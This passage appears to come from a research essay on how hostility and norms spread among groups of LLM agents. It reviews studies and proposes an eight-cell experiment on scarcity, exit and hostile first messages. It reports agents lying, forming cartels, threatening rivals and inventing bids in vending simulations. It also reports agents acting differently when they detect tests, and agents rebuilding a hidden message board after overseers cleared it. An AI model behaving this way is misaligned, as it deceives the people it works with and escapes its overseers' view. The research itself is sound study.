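An urn model from probability theory illustrates how this can build up, although it leaves out most of what real agents do. Put one hostile ball and nine civil balls in an urn. Draw one at random, put it back and add another of the same kind. Each draw stands for a message, and each added ball for the weight of that message in the transcript. If the urn holds $h$ hostile and $c$ civil balls, the expected share of hostile balls after the next draw is

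$$\frac{h}{h+c}\cdot\frac{h+1}{h+c+1}+\frac{c}{h+c}\cdot\frac{h}{h+c+1}=\frac{h}{h+c},$$

which is the share the urn has already. The share moves up and down, but on average it stays where it is, so the current share is also the expected long-run share.

The expected long-run share of hostile messages starts at 1/10. A hostile first draw raises it to 2/11 (18%), and a civil one lowers it to 1/11 (9%). The hundredth draw has little effect because the urn already holds 109 balls, so adding a hostile ball instead of a civil one changes the expected share by 1/110, less than one percentage point. Identical groups can also end up with different shares of hostile messages because of luck in the early draws. After a hostile first draw, there is a 38% chance that more than a fifth of messages will be hostile in the long run, compared with 11% after a civil one.

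Real agents don't have to copy what they read. An agent that answers an insult calmly adds a civil ball after a hostile draw, which reduces the insult's influence. Agents also bring their training and the operator's instructions to every reply, which is like starting with more balls in the urn. With 10 hostile and 90 civil balls, the expected hostile share is 10.9% after a hostile first draw and 9.9% after a civil one, so the first message makes very little difference. If the operator tells every agent to be ruthless, the urn starts out mostly hostile.

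### A hostile first reply

The closest test of a bad start comes from *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), in which agents discussed a post written by a person. The first agent to reply had instructions to be hostile in one version and constructive in the other. The researchers kept the post, the order of replies and the other agents' neutral instructions the same in both versions. They ran 200 pairs of discussions and used a program to score each message's toxicity from 0 to 1.

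The neutral agents wrote more toxic messages when the first reply was hostile. This result excludes the hostile agent's own messages. The neutral agents never saw the hostile agent's instructions, so they were responding to another member rather than to the operator.

However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of coming first. A hostile fifth reply might have affected the messages after it just as much. In some runs the hostile agent also replied several times, so hostile messages were more frequent as well as early. The main experiments used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and newer models may be less likely to respond with hostility.

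Open hostility spread mainly when agents could read the whole transcript. In other runs, they read only the message they were answering and a running summary of the discussion. The summaries dropped the insults and scored below 0.5, the usual threshold for toxic text. Wang and colleagues give the example "the discussion has become heated, with participants expressing strong disagreement". Agents that read such a summary still wrote more toxic messages than agents whose summary came from the neutral version.

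Some of that hostility may have come from the message they were answering rather than from the summary. But the researchers substantially reduced the effect by removing toxic text before the software summarised it. Filtering the finished summary for insults could leave the effect intact, because the summary contains none. A similar problem arose in the AI Village when an agent recorded a colleague's real technical failure as a false claim, in a note that contained an accusation but no rude words.

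### Does it matter who speaks first?

Several studies have used the same agents and changed only the order in which they speak. In *When Order Matters*, Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026) had teams of three agents debate 798 multiple-choice questions. Each team had two copies of a weaker model and one stronger model. The agents spoke in turn for four rounds, and a majority vote on their final answers decided the result.

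To measure influence, the researchers looked at questions on which the two models had disagreed when working alone and the team chose one of their answers. Teams chose the stronger model's answer substantially more often when that model spoke first than when it spoke last, and they were also more accurate.

Part of this may come from the stronger model being outnumbered. When it spoke last, it had already read two messages from copies of the same weaker model, which probably often agreed with each other, whereas it had read none when it spoke first. The experiment therefore changed both the stronger model's place in the order and the number of opposing messages it faced before its first reply.

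*When Order Matters* also cites work by Zhang and colleagues that seems to show the opposite. They shuffled opinions that agents had written independently and found that those placed later in the text had more influence. Both results can be true, since a model may give extra weight to what it has read most recently, while an early speaker changes what later speakers write.

Speaking order has affected other kinds of work too. *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) reports that swapping the order of two reviewing agents raised accuracy on software-repair tasks from 21% to 31%. With three reviewers, a different order raised it from 22% to 40%, although this also changed who spoke second.

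*Beyond Inefficiency* (Moldovan-Mauer and Mangold, 2026) found that in two-agent debates, the agent that spoke first won 58% to 69% of the time, depending on the model and the side it argued. This advantage persisted when the debate included a toxic agent. The researchers suggest that training models to please people also makes them too willing to agree with each other.

The first speaker's influence can fade. *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) tested all six speaking orders for a neutral, a Republican and a Democratic agent. In the opening rounds, all three agents' views were further to the right when the Republican spoke first and further to the left when the Democrat did. By the closing remarks, their views were about the same whether a partisan or the neutral agent had started.

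*CalBench* (2026) found that speaking first gave agents no lasting advantage in scheduling meetings. The first speaker often anchored the negotiation by proposing times or ruling them out. But the average excess cost of the resulting schedule was 1.84 for first speakers and 1.86 for the others, a difference that could easily be chance. Speaking first mainly affected the agents' privacy.

These experiments measured answers, opinions and costs, so they can't show whether hostility would last longer or fade faster. That might depend on whether later messages give agents a reason to change their behavior. Someone arguing about a meeting time eventually has to deal with everyone's calendar, but an insulted agent may have nothing comparable to correct its view of the others.

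### How a convention takes hold

A convention can outlast every message that helped create it. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025), 24 copies of a model played a naming game. The software repeatedly paired two agents at random, and each chose a letter from a list of ten. Both gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent could see only its last five encounters, and its instructions didn't mention a larger group.

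With three of the four models tested, the whole group agreed on one letter by about round 15. Llama 2, the oldest, took longer. Groups of up to 200 agents also reached agreement, although no agent was trying to create a common standard.

In a simpler version with two letters, Llama 3.1 agents chose the same letter again 99.4% of the time after a successful first encounter and switched 97.3% of the time after a failure. An early match therefore led to more attempts with the same letter, which made further matches more likely. Once a group had agreed, it generally stayed that way, even though the first encounters were no longer in any agent's memory. In the human experiments with a moving light, a planted standard faded because people could compare it with what they saw, but these agents could compare their letter only with each other's choices.

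Luck was only part of the explanation. With no history, Llama 3.1 picked M over Q 50.8% of the time, which is consistent with having no preference. By the third encounter, it picked M 56.3% of the time, so testing a single agent before it had met any others would have missed this preference. The model also responded differently to mirror-image histories. An agent that had played M against Q and then Q against M chose M next 84.8% of the time, but with the letters reversed, it chose Q only 45.1% of the time.

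The researchers then tried to overturn established conventions by adding agents that always used the other letter. The share of such agents needed ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and the letter. The 2% case was a single agent in a population of 48. The added agents arrived after the others had settled on a convention and succeeded by repeating their letter, so a frequent message can override an earlier one.

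The naming game rewards agents for matching each other, which makes conventions easy to form. Hostility has no such built-in reward, since agents don't automatically benefit from stealing when another agent steals. The game explains how a pattern could persist once agents have a reason to copy it, but not whether they would copy harmful behavior.

### Small groups and large ones

Early luck matters most in small groups, according to *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026). The researchers used a naming game with two words and the same five-encounter memory, so an agent can have 1,365 possible histories, including no history at all. They recorded how likely each of four models was to choose each word after each history, then used those probabilities to simulate groups far too large to run directly.

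GPT-4o had no clear preference between "White" and "African" when it had no history. The table shows how often groups that reached agreement settled on "African".

| Agents in the group | Groups that settled on "African" |
|---|---|
| 3 | 59.9% |
| 10 | 72.0% |
| 100 | 98.1% |
| 1,000 | 100% |

In a small group, a word that gets ahead by chance soon fills most of the agents' memories. Chance differences average out in a large group, so the result depends on the model's slight tendency to favour one word after certain histories. The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

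Group size could reverse a preference. A single Llama agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". When the options were "her" and "his", groups using two of the models settled on "her" and groups using the other two settled on "his", although single agents of all four types had similar preferences.

If hostile behaviour spreads in a similar way, a bad first message should be more dangerous in a team of five than in a population of a thousand, where the model's own tendencies would dominate. This is a guess, because agents in the naming game meet in pairs, while a message in a group chat reaches everyone at once. Flint and colleagues also simulated only groups of identical models in which any agent could meet any other. Small teams are common, and if luck affects them this much, researchers need many runs to learn what a first message does.

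How readily agents conform also matters. *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, uses a model from physics to predict when small biases take over a group. In theory, this happens once the agents' tendency to conform passes a critical level, which depends on their initial bias and the randomness of their replies. In experiments, the change was more gradual, as the theory predicts for groups of limited size. Mixing different kinds of agents made it more gradual still. The researchers found similar patterns when agents made investment decisions and when they judged other models' answers.

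### Copies that already agree

Agents can also behave alike without influencing each other. Anthropic asked agents in a writing workshop to write short stories on any subject. In several runs, more than one agent called its first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When a group of agents had to build something impressive, more than half chose either a program that draws realistic light or one that translates its own code. Although the agents could talk to each other, those with similar projects ran into the same failures.

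The same thing can happen with harmful choices. Anthropic had agents repeatedly play a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do worse if both betray than if neither does. All the agents adopted the same strategy and betrayed each other at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards. There may have been no single agent that started it. To show that a first message caused the behaviour, an experimenter would need to know what the same agents do without that message.

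Groups of copies are also bad at using information that only one member has. In another Anthropic experiment, four agents had to choose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts they all knew favoured the worse option, but the facts that each agent alone knew, when combined across the group, pointed to the better one. Groups running on Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for the other models. A single agent with all the facts almost always chose correctly.

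Most of these groups would have done better to skip the discussion and toss a coin, which would have been right half the time. Anthropic's explanation is that agents either don't mention what only they know or don't insist on it once the others seem to agree. A group like this might also ignore a member that objects to early bad behaviour, though the experiment didn't test that. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* reports that an OpenAI agent in the Hugging Face break-in also gave its peers' conduct as a reason to continue.

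### Hostile posts on an all-agent platform

Coppolillo, Luceri and Ferrara (2026), in *Harm in AI-Driven Societies*, analysed about eight million English posts and comments on Chirper.ai and classed the most toxic 10% as toxic. Most of the toxic comments were replies to toxic posts, although a substantial number answered harmless ones. Agents that had answered more toxic posts were also more likely to have written toxic comments.

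Coppolillo and colleagues treat this as evidence that exposure makes agents more toxic, but it could also reflect which posts the agents chose to answer. The researchers couldn't see which posts the platform showed each agent, so they counted an agent as exposed only to posts it commented on. An agent with a quarrelsome personality might pick out hostile posts and reply in kind, which would make it look as if other agents had made it hostile. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by deciding what each agent read.

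The apparent effect of repeated exposure could also arise simply because an agent that writes more comments is more likely to write at least one toxic one, even if nothing influences it. If every comment had a 2% chance of being toxic, an agent would have a 64% chance of having written one after 50 comments and a 95% chance after 150. On Chirper, the probability of a toxic comment also rose when agents answered only harmless posts, reaching 100% after about 150 posts. Toxic posts raised it more than harmless ones did, and only this difference needs to be explained by influence or choice.

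The number of toxic posts an agent had answered predicted whether it had ever written a toxic comment. The prediction was right about 87% of the time, compared with 61% for guessing that every agent had written one. This isn't surprising, because busy agents would answer more toxic posts and also write more toxic comments.

Coppolillo and colleagues had a language model check the descriptions that the agents' creators had written, and found that about 68% of the agents that wrote toxic comments had no instructions to do so. Their hostility may have come partly from other agents and partly from the models themselves. Nearly half of the platform's content came from one model, Nous-Capybara, and about a third from GPT-3.5 Turbo.

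Coppolillo and colleagues leave open whether early exposure to toxic posts has lasting effects and whether agents recover after a period of friendlier posts. These are the most important questions about groups that start badly. Researchers could begin to answer them by recording when each agent first saw a toxic post, rather than when it first replied to one.

### When the others don't follow

One hostile agent doesn't necessarily make the others hostile. In *The High Cost of Incivility* (Mangold, 2025), pairs of agents debated controversial topics until one was convinced or a moderator decided they agreed. In some debates, one agent had instructions to be sarcastic or insulting. The neutral agents often restated their arguments, cleared up misunderstandings or tried to calm things down. Mangold observed this by reading the debates, but didn't measure how often the neutral agents became rude.

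The hostility still prolonged debates, which took 20% to 25% more arguments to finish when one agent was mildly or moderately toxic. Moldovan-Mauer and Mangold later repeated the experiment with two smaller models and more aggressive toxicity, and the increase was 74% for GPT-OSS and 143% for Mistral. Toxic agents also won more often than their opponents. This could give other agents a reason to imitate them, but each debate was separate, so agents couldn't learn from earlier results.

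Keluskar, Bhattacharjee and Liu (2026), in *When Does Personality Composition Matter for Multi-Agent LLM Teams?*, tested whether a hostile agent's position in a team matters. They gave one agent a prompt describing it as very unkind, selfish and cold, and put it first, second or third in an otherwise ordinary team. The teams wrote software together or developed research ideas. The table shows the average number of milestones the teams reached.

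| Task and model | Hostile agent first | Hostile agent second | Hostile agent third | All hostile | No hostile agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, GPT-4o | 10.90 | 10.70 | 9.30 | 9.50 | 11.05 |
| Coding, Grok-3 | 12.30 | 7.10 | 7.60 | 10.90 | 14.15 |
| Coding, DeepSeek V3.1 | 9.20 | 5.33 | 10.10 | 8.80 | 12.06 |
| Research, GPT-4o | 9.70 | 4.20 | 7.60 | 3.53 | 10.47 |
| Research, Grok-3 | 13.60 | 12.90 | 13.10 | 11.83 | 17.00 |
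| Research, DeepSeek V3.1 | 6.10 | 7.67 | 4.00 | 5.82 | 9.75 |

In four of the six rows, the hostile agent did the least damage when it came first. If a bad start were especially harmful, we'd expect the opposite. Keluskar and colleagues suggest that an agent in first position can act as a useful critic. But this was a pilot study, and some results look like noise. For example, a Grok-3 coding team with one hostile agent in second place reached fewer milestones than an all-hostile team. The table also measures finished work, so a team could score well even if its members treated each other badly.

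In the teams where everyone was hostile, hostility hurt coding less than research. Three of the four models completed about as much coding as usual, even though most of the teams argued constantly. Keluskar and colleagues think this is because code has to follow strict rules however well the agents writing it get along. In research, the number of milestones GPT-4o reached fell by two thirds, while Claude Sonnet 4's didn't fall.

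The wording of the operator's prompt explains some of the damage. When Keluskar and colleagues described the agents as direct, candid and sceptical of consensus instead of unkind and cold, GPT-4o teams reached 8.90 research milestones, up from 3.53. Grok-3 and DeepSeek teams improved very little with the same change. The prompt stays in an agent's context throughout, so a hostile agent in these teams was hostile in every message. The experiment didn't test what happens when an agent makes one rude remark and then behaves normally.

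A friendly start may protect a group. In *Evolving AI Collectives Enhance Human Diversity and Enable Self-Regulation* (2024), Lai, Potter and colleagues let ten Claude 2.1 agents chat with partners of their choice for 30 rounds. Some of these agents then played a two-player public goods game with $100 each, as did agents with no shared history. One agent played first with a partner that contributed nothing, then with a normal partner.

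Agents without a history had contributed $72.50 on average, but gave $34 after meeting the free-rider. In the next game, their partners cut their own contributions from $80 to $27, although they had never met the free-rider. Agents from the friendly group reacted less. One cut its contribution from $100 to $79.75 in one series of games and to $86.75 in another, and its partners didn't reduce theirs.

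Friendly conversation might have built trust, as Lai and colleagues believe, or it might only have filled the agents' context with cooperative language. Either way, the free-rider had to compete with a long record of good behaviour. The evidence comes from one group, and the same agent met the free-rider in both series, so another group might not have been as resilient.

Resistance also depends on whether agents can recognise an unreliable member. Anthropic gave an agent reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied, without warning it that any might be unreliable. The agent could catch the liar by comparing the reports, which overlapped. As the scout lied more, Claude Mythos 5 still made the right choice about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%. The agent in this test had three honest scouts to rely on, whereas the Claude agents that began stealing in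 *Emergence World*'s mixed town lived among several other models. Being outnumbered may have made it harder for them to keep good habits.

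## Testing whether the three conditions cause the harm

Nobody seems to have varied scarcity, exit and early norms in one experiment with AI agents. A few studies vary two similar conditions, but they measure votes, contributions or survival rather than how often agents harm each other. A proper test would need eight versions of one simulation and at least 160 complete runs. That many runs is realistic, since Anthropic ran its scenario of a conflict over one server 120 times for each model.

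### Studies that come close

*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) combines scarcity with expulsion. Agents sharing a lake voted on laws that would exile either the voter or another agent. The researchers collected 5,760 ballots across eight models, three levels of supply and 12 versions of the accompanying explanation.

Without an added explanation, agents accepted their own exile 4% of the time when fish were abundant, 8% when the lake was under pressure and 34% when the shortage was fatal. These figures probably represent 3, 6 and 27 votes out of 80. So a severe shortage made some agents more willing to sacrifice themselves, which is different from turning on each other. But one of the added explanations raised support for exiling a peer by 13 percentage points and kept self-exile at 2.5% even in the fatal shortage. Telling agents that the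 exiled member would die lowered support by only 10 points.

Exile doesn't let agents choose to leave, because the group decides who goes. Each ballot was also a single answer, so the study can't show how agents would have treated each other over time.

Gupta and colleagues came closer to testing scarcity together with a bad start. They tested slow and fast fish regrowth, each with selfish and altruistic starting beliefs, and found that the beliefs had no consistent effect across models. However, the operator supplied those beliefs rather than another member, and the study measured how long the group survived.

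*Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents* (2026) shows how to set an early norm precisely. Groups of ten played a public goods game with zero, one or two programmed members that always contributed everything. The study also varied whether agents could see individual contributions and whether they knew when the game would end. The programmed members never left, so the design can't show whether their influence would have lasted after they were gone.

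In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026), eight agents in arbitrarily named teams divided points between a teammate and an outsider. After ten rounds, each agent had a log of about thirty events. In some experiments the researchers wrote this log themselves, so they controlled what each agent believed the others had done. They also compared a version in which agents could give points without losing any of their own with one in which they lost every point they gave away. However, losing points by giving them away is different from scarcity, and favouring a teammate is a mild harm.

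### An experiment with eight cells

Suppose eight agents running the same model work in a shared environment for 60 turns. Each has its own list of small jobs for its own user. An agent can do one job per turn, and each job uses four units of energy. At the start of every turn, a shared energy pool refills and each agent can claim up to six units. If the claims exceed the pool, the software cuts them all in the same proportion. Agents can store claimed energy they don't use, but unclaimed energy expires.

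| Condition | Mild setting | Harsh setting |
|---|---|---|
| Supply | 48 units a turn | 24 units a turn |
| Exit | An agent can leave at the start of any turn | No agent can leave |
| First message | Civil | Hostile |

Combining the settings in every possible way gives eight cells. The model, the tools and the rest of the instructions are the same in all of them.

With 48 units, every agent can claim the maximum without leaving another short. With 24, an equal share is three units, enough for three jobs every four turns. No agent shuts down for lack of energy. This avoids the problem in Pasichnyk's survival experiment, where deaths left fewer agents to attack or be attacked.

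An agent that leaves keeps its store and carries on alone, with enough energy for half the work that an equal share would have allowed. That comes to two units a turn in the ample cells and one and a half in the scarce ones, so leaving reduces an agent's work by the same proportion in both. The pool has to shrink by an eighth of its original size with each departure. Otherwise, two departures in a scarce cell would leave six agents sharing 24 units, ending the shortage.

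The drawback is that the others lose nothing when an agent leaves, so leaving can't work as a threat. Researchers could test such a threat by adding jobs that need two agents working together.

A ninth, scripted member writes the first message, and the organiser then moves that member to another project. The message has a civil version and a hostile version, which contain the same information and are about the same length. The civil one might be "Two jobs failed their checks. Could whoever did them take another look?" and the hostile one "Two jobs failed their checks. Whoever did them is useless and should be ashamed." Agents can read only the last ten turns of the chat and keep no private notes, so they can't see the message from turn 12 onward. Harm that continues after that can't be a direct reaction to it.

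The experiment must give agents ways to hurt each other and ways to deal with a grievance peacefully. In this design, an agent can steal energy from a colleague's store or delete a colleague's finished job. It can also give energy away, object in the chat or report a problem to the organiser. Deleting a job, unlike stealing energy, helps nobody, including the agent that does it. If scarcity increased only theft, need would be enough to explain it. If scarcity also increased deletions, the agents would be behaving more like the herders in Namibia who paid to destroy a stranger's money.

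### What to count

The basic measure is the number of harmful acts per living agent per turn, where an agent counts as living until it leaves the group. Eight agents over 60 turns give 480 agent-turns, so 24 harmful acts are a rate of 0.05. If three agents leave after turn 20, the total falls to 360 agent-turns, and the same 24 acts are a rate of 0.067.

This rate can rise when victims leave, even though nobody has become more hostile, because the aggressive agents then make up more of the group. Researchers should therefore also report harm per original member, which stays at 0.05 in this example.

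How harm changes over time matters as much as its average level. If a hostile opening message raises harm only up to turn 11, it has provoked a quarrel. If harm is still higher in turns 41 to 60, long after the message and its author have gone, the message has probably started a norm.

The researchers also need to decide in advance what counts as a corrosive run. For a baseline, they can place one agent at a time with seven scripted colleagues that take their share, post routine progress notes and never react. Combining eight of these solo runs gives an artificial group whose agents never interacted. A real run counts as corrosive if at least three agents took part in the harm and the rate of harm in the last 20 turns is higher than in 95% of the artificial groups with the same supply. The comparison with artificial groups accounts for agents that would steal from anyone when short of energy,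 and the three-agent minimum excludes runs in which a single agent keeps stealing.

Theft and deletion are easy to count from the software's records. Counting lies and insults requires raters who don't know which cell of the experiment a message came from. It would be better to report these separately than to add rude remarks and destroyed jobs into one total.

### How many runs

Suppose 20% of runs turn corrosive with ample supply and 40% with scarce supply. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of a false alarm, which correspond to the numbers 0.84 and 1.96 in the standard formula. The number of runs needed at each level of supply is

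$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(0.2 \times 0.8 + 0.4 \times 0.6)}{(0.4 - 0.2)^2} \approx 78.$$

About 80 runs with ample supply and 80 with scarce supply are therefore enough. Each supply level covers four of the eight cells, so each cell needs 20 runs. The same 160 runs also compare exit with no exit and a civil opening with a hostile one, because each comparison splits them in half. Testing the three conditions in separate experiments would take 480 runs.

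The conditions may also interact, meaning that one changes the effect of another. The following invented figures show an interaction of 20 percentage points.

| First message | Corrosive runs, ample supply | Corrosive runs, scarce supply | Effect of scarcity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil | 20% | 30% | 10 points |
| Hostile | 20% | 50% | 30 points |

On average, scarcity still adds 20 points. But estimating the interaction means comparing four groups of 40 runs instead of two groups of 80. There are twice as many averages, each with twice the variance, so the variance of the result is four times as large. Detecting the interaction takes four times as many runs, or 640 in total. With 160, the chance of detecting it would be about 29%.

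| What the experiment should detect | Runs per cell | Total runs |
|---|---|---|
| One condition raises the rate from 20% to 40% | 20 | 160 |
| Two conditions interact by 20 points | 80 | 640 |
| All three conditions interact by 20 points | 320 | 2,560 |
| One condition raises the rate from 2% to 4% | about 285 | about 2,280 |

The last row matters for well-behaved models. If their groups rarely turn corrosive, it takes many runs to detect even a condition that doubles the risk, so a small experiment that finds no effect would be only weak evidence that there is none.

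It's tempting to save money by counting messages instead of runs, since one run produces hundreds. But the messages in a run all follow from the same opening and the same early accidents. If a theft in turn 3 sets off a feud, the next hundred hostile messages are consequences of that theft, and they tell us little about what would happen in another group. For $m$ turns with an average correlation of $\rho$ between them, the equivalent number of independent turns is

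$$\frac{m}{1 + (m-1)\rho}.$$

With a modest correlation of $\rho = 0.1$ between turns, 480 turns give as much information as fewer than ten independent observations. A longer run doesn't help, because that number can't exceed $1/\rho$, which is ten. All of those observations would also come from one group with one opening and one level of supply, so measuring how much groups in the same cell differ requires another run.

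*Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents* analysed 972 agents, but these apparently made up only 108 groups, or three for each of 36 combinations of experimental settings. The researchers also set the models' randomness to zero, so groups with the same settings could have been near-repeats of each other.

### Training that looks like a bad environment

Even a large experiment could mislead if something other than the three conditions caused the harm. The most important alternative is the model's training, and Vending-Bench Arena illustrates it best. In this simulation, built by the testing company Andon Labs, agents run competing vending machines at one location for a simulated year and can email each other and their suppliers.

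Claude Opus 4.7 did well in Andon Labs' vending simulations but behaved badly. Anthropic writes in its *System Card* (2026) for the successor model, Opus 4.8, that training Opus 4.7 in business skills and in withstanding hostile agents contributed to misconduct, including dishonesty. Anthropic left this training out for Opus 4.8. Anderson writes that lies, illegal cartels, threats to rivals and refusals to pay refunds then disappeared.

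The change was less complete than that. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports no deception or power-seeking of the kind seen in earlier models. Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, though less often, and frequently threatened a price war against agents that undercut the agreed price. It also did worse at running the business. In the single-player version, which starts with $500, it finished with $2,992 at its highest reasoning setting, compared with $10,937 for Opus 4.7. It sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent suppliers.

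Later models behaved worse again. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. Two models with the same underlying rate would differ by at least this much about 10% of the time. Fable 5 also planned to make a competitor dependent on it for supplies so that it could dictate the competitor's prices. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 then earned a record average of $11,182 while inventing supplier bids and breaking agreements with rivals.

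Threats and broken agreements can make a group corrosive in a way that cartels don't, because the victims are other members. Training was at least part of the cause of this behaviour, though someone who saw only the Opus 4.7 results might have blamed competition. Competition could still matter. According to *Andon Labs*, a reference page about the company, the Arena's instructions for Claude Mythos Preview included a threat to shut down less profitable agents. Training may have determined how the models responded to that kind of pressure.

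Every agent in the eight-cell experiment runs on the same model, so training can't explain a difference between cells, but it can make the results of the whole experiment differ from one model to another. In one simulated auction, *emergent price fixing by llm auction agents* found serious collusion in 75% of games with Grok 4 and 32% with Claude Sonnet 4. That gap is more than twice the 20-point effect that 160 runs can detect, so researchers would have to repeat all eight cells with several models. It would be even better if a developer could train two versions of one model, with and without the suspect training, and run the experiment on both.

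### Does working in a group lower standards by itself?

Agents can also behave worse in a group with ample resources, no rivals and a polite start. Shen and colleagues compared one agent with an organisation of agents on consulting and software tasks. They deliberately excluded competition, yet the organisations' work was less ethical than the single agent's.

Their transcripts suggest why. Managers split each project into narrow tasks, and ethical concerns that weren't written into a task tended to get lost. A lone agent saw the whole problem and always considered ethical concerns. In the consulting organisations, agents that raised objections got no answer, and colleagues then stopped including them in emails. In the software teams, reviewers often approved work without checking it against their own.

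The same process could also lead members to harm each other. An agent told to free up disk space might delete a colleague's files without asking whose they were. The eight-cell experiment avoids this by giving every agent a complete job of its own.

Shen and colleagues also show how to analyse an interaction. They tested single agents and organisations with both Claude Opus 4.1 and the newer Opus 4.5, then fitted

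$$\text{score} = \beta_1 \times \text{organisation} + \beta_2 \times \text{newer model} + \beta_3 \times (\text{organisation} \times \text{newer model}),$$

leaving out the constant and the differences between tasks. Here $\beta_1$ is the organisation's ethical penalty with the older model, and $\beta_1 + \beta_3$ is the penalty with the newer one. Scores run from 0 to 1.

| Task | Organisation's effect on ethics, Opus 4.1 | Organisation's effect on ethics, Opus 4.5 |
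|---|---|---|
| Consulting proposals | −0.483 | −0.045 |
| Deciding whom to treat for sepsis | −0.154 | −0.007 |
| Recommending news articles | −0.142 | −0.142 |

With the newer model, the penalty almost disappeared in two tasks. In the third, single agents and organisations became more ethical by the same amount, so the gap between them didn't change. GPT-4.1 showed no such gap, partly because its single agents also scored low. If even the effect of being in a group depends this much on the model and the task, one positive result on scarcity or exit shouldn't count for much until others have repeated it with other models and tasks.

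### Orders, tools and wording

Incompatible orders can start a fight without any of the three conditions, as in the conflict over one server. The jobs in the eight-cell experiment don't conflict, so all eight agents can succeed if energy is plentiful. The mildest cell, with ample supply, an exit and a civil opening, is also a check on the design. If groups in that cell turn corrosive too, something in the jobs or tools is probably responsible.

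Agents may read a list of tools as a suggestion. An agent with a tool for arson, like the agents in *Emergence World*, may conclude that it is supposed to use it. But agents don't always use the harmful tools they are offered. Hansen and colleagues found that agents hardly ever used cheap sabotage.

If the list of actions is the same in every cell, it can't explain a difference between cells. But scarcity might matter only when agents are given an action labeled "steal". Researchers could test this by repeating the experiment with ordinary tools for moving and deleting files, so that agents would have to think of theft themselves.

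The instructions can also resemble fiction, as Pasichnyk's "survival arena" might. This risk is greatest in the scarce cells, where a dramatic description of the shortage could cause harm that the shortage alone doesn't. The safest wording gives only the numbers, such as 24 units for eight agents. Researchers could also write five or six versions of the instructions and assign them at random within each cell. If scarcity increases harm under only one version, the wording is probably part of the cause.

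In groups with mixed models, one model may start the trouble and another join in. In five Arena runs with three models, Andon Labs found that Fable 5 proposed every price-fixing deal, while Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals and GPT-5.5 refused them. A count of runs with cartels would not show which model did what. Mixed groups are worth testing because real agents will often meet other companies' models, but they should be tested in a second experiment, with each model's name and speaking position assigned at random.

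### When agents recognise a test

Current models often notice that a simulation isn't real. Anthropic's *System Card* reports that, in tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute, an early version of Opus 4.8 could tell real usage records from artificial copies of the same tasks 79% of the time, compared with 68% for Opus 4.7.

This could make an agent behave better, because it expects someone to grade it, or worse, because no real person can get hurt. Andon Labs saw both. Fable 5 considered skipping a payment because the customers were simulated. Opus 4.8 sometimes declined to fix prices because the simulation might punish it, whereas the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave ethical reasons for declining.

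Agents that recognize they are being tested bias the comparison between cells mainly if they are more common in some cells than in others. A hostile message from a stranger may look staged, and a severe shortage may look like a game. After each run, researchers could ask a fresh copy of the model how likely the transcript was to be a test, as Anthropic did with its evaluations. If one cell looked much more artificial than the others, they would have to rewrite it.

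More realistic material helps disguise a test. Opus 4.8, for example, had more trouble spotting tests that began with long stretches of real work sessions. Anthropic also suppressed the model's internal signs of recognising a test and found only modest changes in its behaviour. This is reassuring for that one model, but those tests didn't involve eight agents competing for energy.

### What simulations are good for

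Researchers can run experiments on simulated agents that they could never run on a human group or a company's working systems. They can cut supply in half, remove the exit and insult every agent at a chosen moment, then repeat the experiment hundreds of times. They can also save a group at turn 30 and restart it from there with more energy, to see whether its members become kinder to each other.

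Longer simulations may show behaviour that short tests miss. According to Live Science, *Emergence World* compares ordinary agent tests to exams and argues that agents need time and a varied environment to show how they behave. But longer runs cost more, so the same budget buys fewer of them. A few very long runs can show that a behaviour is possible, but testing what causes it takes many runs.

*From Blueprint to Reality* (2026) used agents to simulate how trust develops in communities and found them useful for studying average effects and mechanisms. Agents don't get tired or moody, so the effects of trust and norms are clearer. In the simulation, their responses varied only one-twentieth as much as people's, and they reacted less to a general tradition of mutual help than to an explicit signal, such as a recommendation from a known authority. A test of early norms could therefore fail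 because its norm was too vague for agents to notice.

Agents and people can also produce similar results for different reasons. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) had nine models repeat an experiment in which hundreds of people played a prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours on a network. The models produced very different levels of cooperation. The closest match, a version of Llama 4, reproduced the early fall and later levelling off in cooperation seen in people. But people differed from each other about two and a half times as much as the agents did on the same grid-shaped network, and the agents responded differently than people did to what their neighbours had done.

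This is a serious objection to using agents as substitutes for people, but it matters less here because agents are the subject of the experiment. Even if agents' motives are nothing like ours, a shortage that makes them steal is still a problem for whoever runs them. The objection does mean that if scarcity affected agents and people in the same way, that wouldn't be a reason to expect the same of exit or early norms.

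The bigger weakness is that a simulated world's rules are invented, so an effect might depend on the price of a job, the size of the pool or the ten-turn memory. Researchers would have to vary these details before applying the result to agents on a company's servers.

### What records from deployed systems could add

Unlike simulations, real systems involve genuine work and a very large number of groups, and they have already produced at least one surprising result. According to Anderson, OpenAI cleared a hidden message board that its agents had set up during the Hugging Face break-in, without noticing what it was, and the agents eventually set it up again. A shared practice may have survived the deletion of its records, or copies of one model, stuck on the same task, may have come up with the same trick twice.

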